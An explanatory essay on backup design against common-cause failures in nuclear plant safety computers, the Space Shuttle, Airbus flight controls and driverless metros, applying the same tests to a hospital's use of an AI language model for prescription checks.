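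The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1993 policy on digital safety systems is known as SECY-93-087, after the staff paper behind it. *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* gives its main requirements. A company that wants to install a digital safety system must look for faults that could make all copies of the system fail together, and work out the effect of each such failure in every accident covered by the plant's safety report. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a "diverse means" of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect. The control room must also have displays and manual controls that do not depend on the safety computers.

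The NRC later relaxed the requirement for a diverse means. According to *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), a plant now needs one only if the shared failure would significantly increase its risk and the company cannot show that other precautions are adequate.

Judging the risk would normally require estimating how often the computers will fail together. Dorman (2022) writes in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that the industry has too little experience to estimate this with confidence. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) therefore lets a company assume that the shared failure happens and calculate how much more often the reactor core would be damaged. The failure counts as insignificant only if it adds less than one in a million to the annual chance of core damage and less than one in 10 million to the annual chance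 of a large early release of radioactivity.

Suppose a plant needs the computers about once in 10,000 years, and its other defences would fail to prevent core damage in 1 of 1,000 such cases. Losing the computers then adds a core damage risk of 1 in 10 million per year, which is below the limit. If the plant needs them once every ten years, losing them adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, a hundred times the limit.

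An organisation deciding whether to keep practised staff could borrow this method, since it rarely knows the chance of joint failure either. But it may then pay for protection against failures that would almost never happen. Better data could help, but *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still describes reliable estimates for digital components as a challenge.

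### When the NRC accepts another machine

The diverse backup can be an automatic system, including one the plant already has. US reactors, for example, have separate equipment that can shut them down if the main protection system fails to. The company has to show that the same fault is unlikely to disable both systems.

A company can also build the difference into the digital system. Each part must be able to do the job alone, and the parts cannot share a power supply, memory or communications link whose failure could stop them all. They also cannot share maintenance tools that could introduce a fault into every part. A hospital would break this last condition if its contractor used one program to configure three AI systems.

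Thorough testing can replace diversity, but only for very simple devices, because the tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. The NRC also lets an ordinary control system that runs every day serve as a backup without meeting extra quality standards, but if the system normally sits idle, the company must demonstrate that it will work.

The IAEA reports that countries have different design rules for diverse backups and have not agreed on how different two systems need to be. The NRC has a method for scoring diversity but tells reviewers not to rely on the score alone, because nobody has benchmarked the method.

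Bishop describes how Canada's CANDU reactors use two different computer systems, each of which triggers a separate shutdown mechanism. Either system can stop the reactor, which avoids the common difficulty of choosing between diverse systems' answers when they differ.

### When the NRC accepts an operator

A person can also serve as the diverse means if she has enough time to act. NRC (2016) tells companies to compare the time available before the accident becomes too serious with the time operators need to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. The plan must leave a margin for mistakes, and one acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single plausible error. NRC staff examine the plan more closely if the margin is under 30 minutes.

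The company then has to test the plan in real time on a simulator that matches the plant. Every crew takes part, and the operators must hold current licences. Each crew has to finish within the time available, with the margin included. The company must then monitor whether operators keep the necessary skills. If crews cannot act in time, the NRC tells the company to consider automation, which is different from letting operators lose their skills because a machine exists.

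Manual controls are also required, even where the diverse backup is an automatic system. Dorman explains that without independent controls, operators could not run the most important safety functions by hand if a shared fault disabled the computers. These functions are controlling the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, sealing the containment building and keeping it intact. The controls should connect to the equipment downstream of the computers, so a faulty computer cannot block an operator's command.

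Operators need independent displays for a similar reason. The NRC warns that if emergency cooling only partly starts but the display shows that it succeeded, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if cooling had not started at all.

The industry's trade group wanted the NRC to take risk into account for manual controls too. Dorman's staff thought this impractical, but in 2023 the commissioners added an exception for plants whose design is comparably safe without manual controls. So the NRC does not require human control in every case, but a company has to justify leaving it out.

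### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle had four main computers that ran identical software, so a fault in that software could have affected all four. The software for the first flight filled more than 400,000 words of computer memory. NASA engineers estimated that testing every combination of its branches would take more than 10,000 years of computer time.

In the Shuttle's original design, a fifth computer did only less critical work, such as managing the vehicle's systems. NASA later also gave it separately written flight software so it could serve as a backup. Chevers recalls in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel asked for a backup partly because the crew, unlike Apollo astronauts, had no way to fly without computers. People still decided when to use the backup. According to NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics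 System*, a manual switch transferred control to the fifth computer.

The backup was also simpler than the main software. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), it held only what the crew needed to reach orbit or return safely, control the vehicle and manage its systems on the way up and down. Even so, it grew from about 12,000 words for the early landing tests to almost 100,000 for orbital flights.

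The two programs were less separate than NASA intended. To save money, the backup team reused data from the main software's tests. In one test case the programs agreed very closely, and both were wrong. Chevers writes that the error would not have greatly affected the flight, but the team did more independent analysis afterwards. It also created about 100 extra test cases with extreme starting conditions, because the backup would take over only after something had gone badly wrong.

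On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Space Shuttle's planned first launch, the crew and technicians could not get the backup software to start properly alongside the main software (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*). NASA postponed the launch by two days. The cause was a timing error in the main software. The backup had therefore revealed a real fault, although later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with it.

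*Statistical Software Engineering* (National Academies, 1996) reports that no crew had used the space shuttle's backup software in 15 years of flights. NASA had also dropped a plan to try it in orbit. The flight record therefore shows that the main software was reliable, but not whether the backup would have worked.

### Airbus's flight computers

In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers carry the pilots' commands to the wings and tail. Airbus used forced diversity to protect against shared faults. Two computers control the elevators and ailerons, while three of another type control the spoilers and can also move the elevators. The two types come from different manufacturers and use different processors and software. Bishop explains that Airbus also pairs different computing units so that one checks the other. If they disagree too much, the pair shuts down and another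 pair with a different mix of software takes over.

Airbus also kept mechanical connections to the rudder and the tail's trim, so that pilots could hold the plane steady while they restored the computers. On the later A380 and A350, it replaced these connections with an electrical backup that has its own control unit and power supply. Pilots still fly the plane in this mode, but their commands take a different route.

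Other manufacturers have made different choices. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp) surveyed past civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred way to protect against shared software failures.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus traced the likely cause to an elevator and aileron computer, and said that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a recent version of the computer's software. On 28 November, Airbus announced that about 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, and European regulators ordered airlines to fix them before they carried passengers again.

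The different computers did not prevent the drop, but it was brief, the autopilot stayed on and the crew landed safely. The worldwide disruption was also short because most planes only needed an earlier version of the software, which engineers could load in a few hours. By 1 December, fewer than 100 planes still needed work. Airlines could wait for the fix because a parked plane is safe. Without the older software, thousands of planes might have stayed on the ground for much longer.

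### Metro trains without drivers

Driverless metros show that automation can sometimes replace human operators safely. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, and Paris converted its oldest metro line to driverless trains in 2011 and 2012.

A metro train has a much better safe state than a plane. Its emergency brakes come on if it loses power or contact with the control system, and the signalling keeps other trains away. Driving it is also a narrow task. The train follows a fixed track that barriers or tunnels separate from traffic, and engineers can specify exactly when it may move. For Paris's Line 14, which opened without drivers in 1998, engineers proved mathematically that the safety-critical software met its specification.

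Because the task changes little, evidence of safety builds up quickly. A line with 500 trips a day completes about 180,000 a year. One year without a serious failure would show, with 99% confidence, that such failures happen on no more than about 1 trip in 40,000. Operators of later lines could also learn from decades of experience elsewhere.

Stopping is not always safe, because a train on fire should normally continue to the next station. In June 2019 a driverless train in Yokohama set off in the wrong direction and hit a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. A broken wire had kept the motors from receiving the command to reverse, and the control system did not detect the fault. The operator put drivers on its trains for much of that summer, which it could do only because it still had people who knew how to drive them. Most driverless lines likewise keep staff who can monitor trains,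 rescue passengers and move a stranded train by hand.

### Five tests for a backup

None of these industries uses a single checklist, but five questions recur in their decisions:

| Test | Nuclear plant | Space Shuttle | Airbus A320 | Driverless metro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which common cause must the backup survive?** | A design fault in the safety computers | A fault in the main software | A fault in one type of computer, or a loss of power | A failure of the train's control system |
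| **What shows that the backup is different?** | A documented analysis of shared faults and parts | Separately written software and extra tests | Different makers, processors and software | Brakes that need no computer or power |
| **Is there time for a person to act?** | Only if every crew can do so in a simulator | Yes, to switch to the backup | Yes, because pilots are already at the controls | Not needed for an emergency stop |
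| **Is there a safe state?** | Shutdown, but the core still needs cooling | None until landing | None until landing | Stopped, in most cases |
| **Who practises taking over?** | Licensed operators | Astronauts in simulators | Pilots in simulators | Staff who can move trains by hand |

A metro can run without a driver mainly because it can stop safely. An airliner can't stop in the air, so it carries trained pilots as well as computers of different designs.

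### Applying the tests to AI models

Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose language model to check prescriptions and wants a rival company's model as its backup. The hospital can fairly easily identify some common causes of failure, such as a shared cloud provider or a government order. It is harder to identify the mistakes that both models might make, because developers publish little about their training data.

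Showing that the models differ is harder still. A protection system has a written limit for each reading, but nobody can fully specify a correct prescription check for every patient. Testing a model on every input is also impossible. A device with 30 on-off inputs has about a billion combinations, whereas a 20-word question drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁸⁰ possible versions.

Knight and Leveson's programs showed that systems built by separate developers are not necessarily different. An NRC classification divides diversity strategies into those that use different technologies, different approaches within one technology, or different architectures within one technology. Two transformer models trained on similar text might not qualify even for the last group. The hospital would do better to measure how often both models miss the same errors in its own past prescriptions. It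 could also add a rule-based dose limit, which is narrow enough to specify and test.

Any such evidence can stop being valid when a supplier updates its model. The NRC accepts test results only if the tested system accurately represents the one the plant will install. The A320's faulty software was a newer version of a program that had worked for years, and the 2023 air traffic failure also followed a software rewrite. A hospital should therefore ask for a fixed version, notice of any change and continued access to the previous version. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may refuse, or retire the old version anyway. A hospital can avoid this problem by using a downloaded model, but it then has to maintain the model itself.

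Whether people can take over depends on the time available. Suppose the model stops working two hours before the next urgent doses are due. Pharmacists need 15 minutes to organise themselves and 65 to check the urgent prescriptions, leaving 40 minutes. If the worst plausible mistake, such as working from an old list, takes 30 minutes to correct, the plan works. If the hospital has since halved its team, the checks alone take 130 minutes and the plan fails. A second model might then be the only backup fast enough for those doses.

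When a system fails silently, the time available to respond starts running out at the first wrong answer, before anyone knows about the failure. The hospital needs the equivalent of the NRC's independent displays, such as pharmacists who check a random sample of prescriptions without seeing the model's answers.

The safe state varies with the prescription too. A pharmacist can hold an order for vitamins until the next day, but a patient with sepsis may die if antibiotics arrive late. The same model might write letters and summarise meetings, and the hospital should judge the backup for each use separately. Full nuclear-style testing would be excessive for most office work. The NRC requires less for the control room's air conditioning than for reactor shutdown, because operators have other ways to cope if the air conditioning fails.

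The hospital could switch the model off during a planned exercise and time how long each pharmacy team takes to handle urgent prescriptions with only the staff normally on duty. The exercise should include opening patients' records and approving drugs without the AI software, because even a well-practised pharmacist cannot take over if the only list of prescriptions is inside that software.
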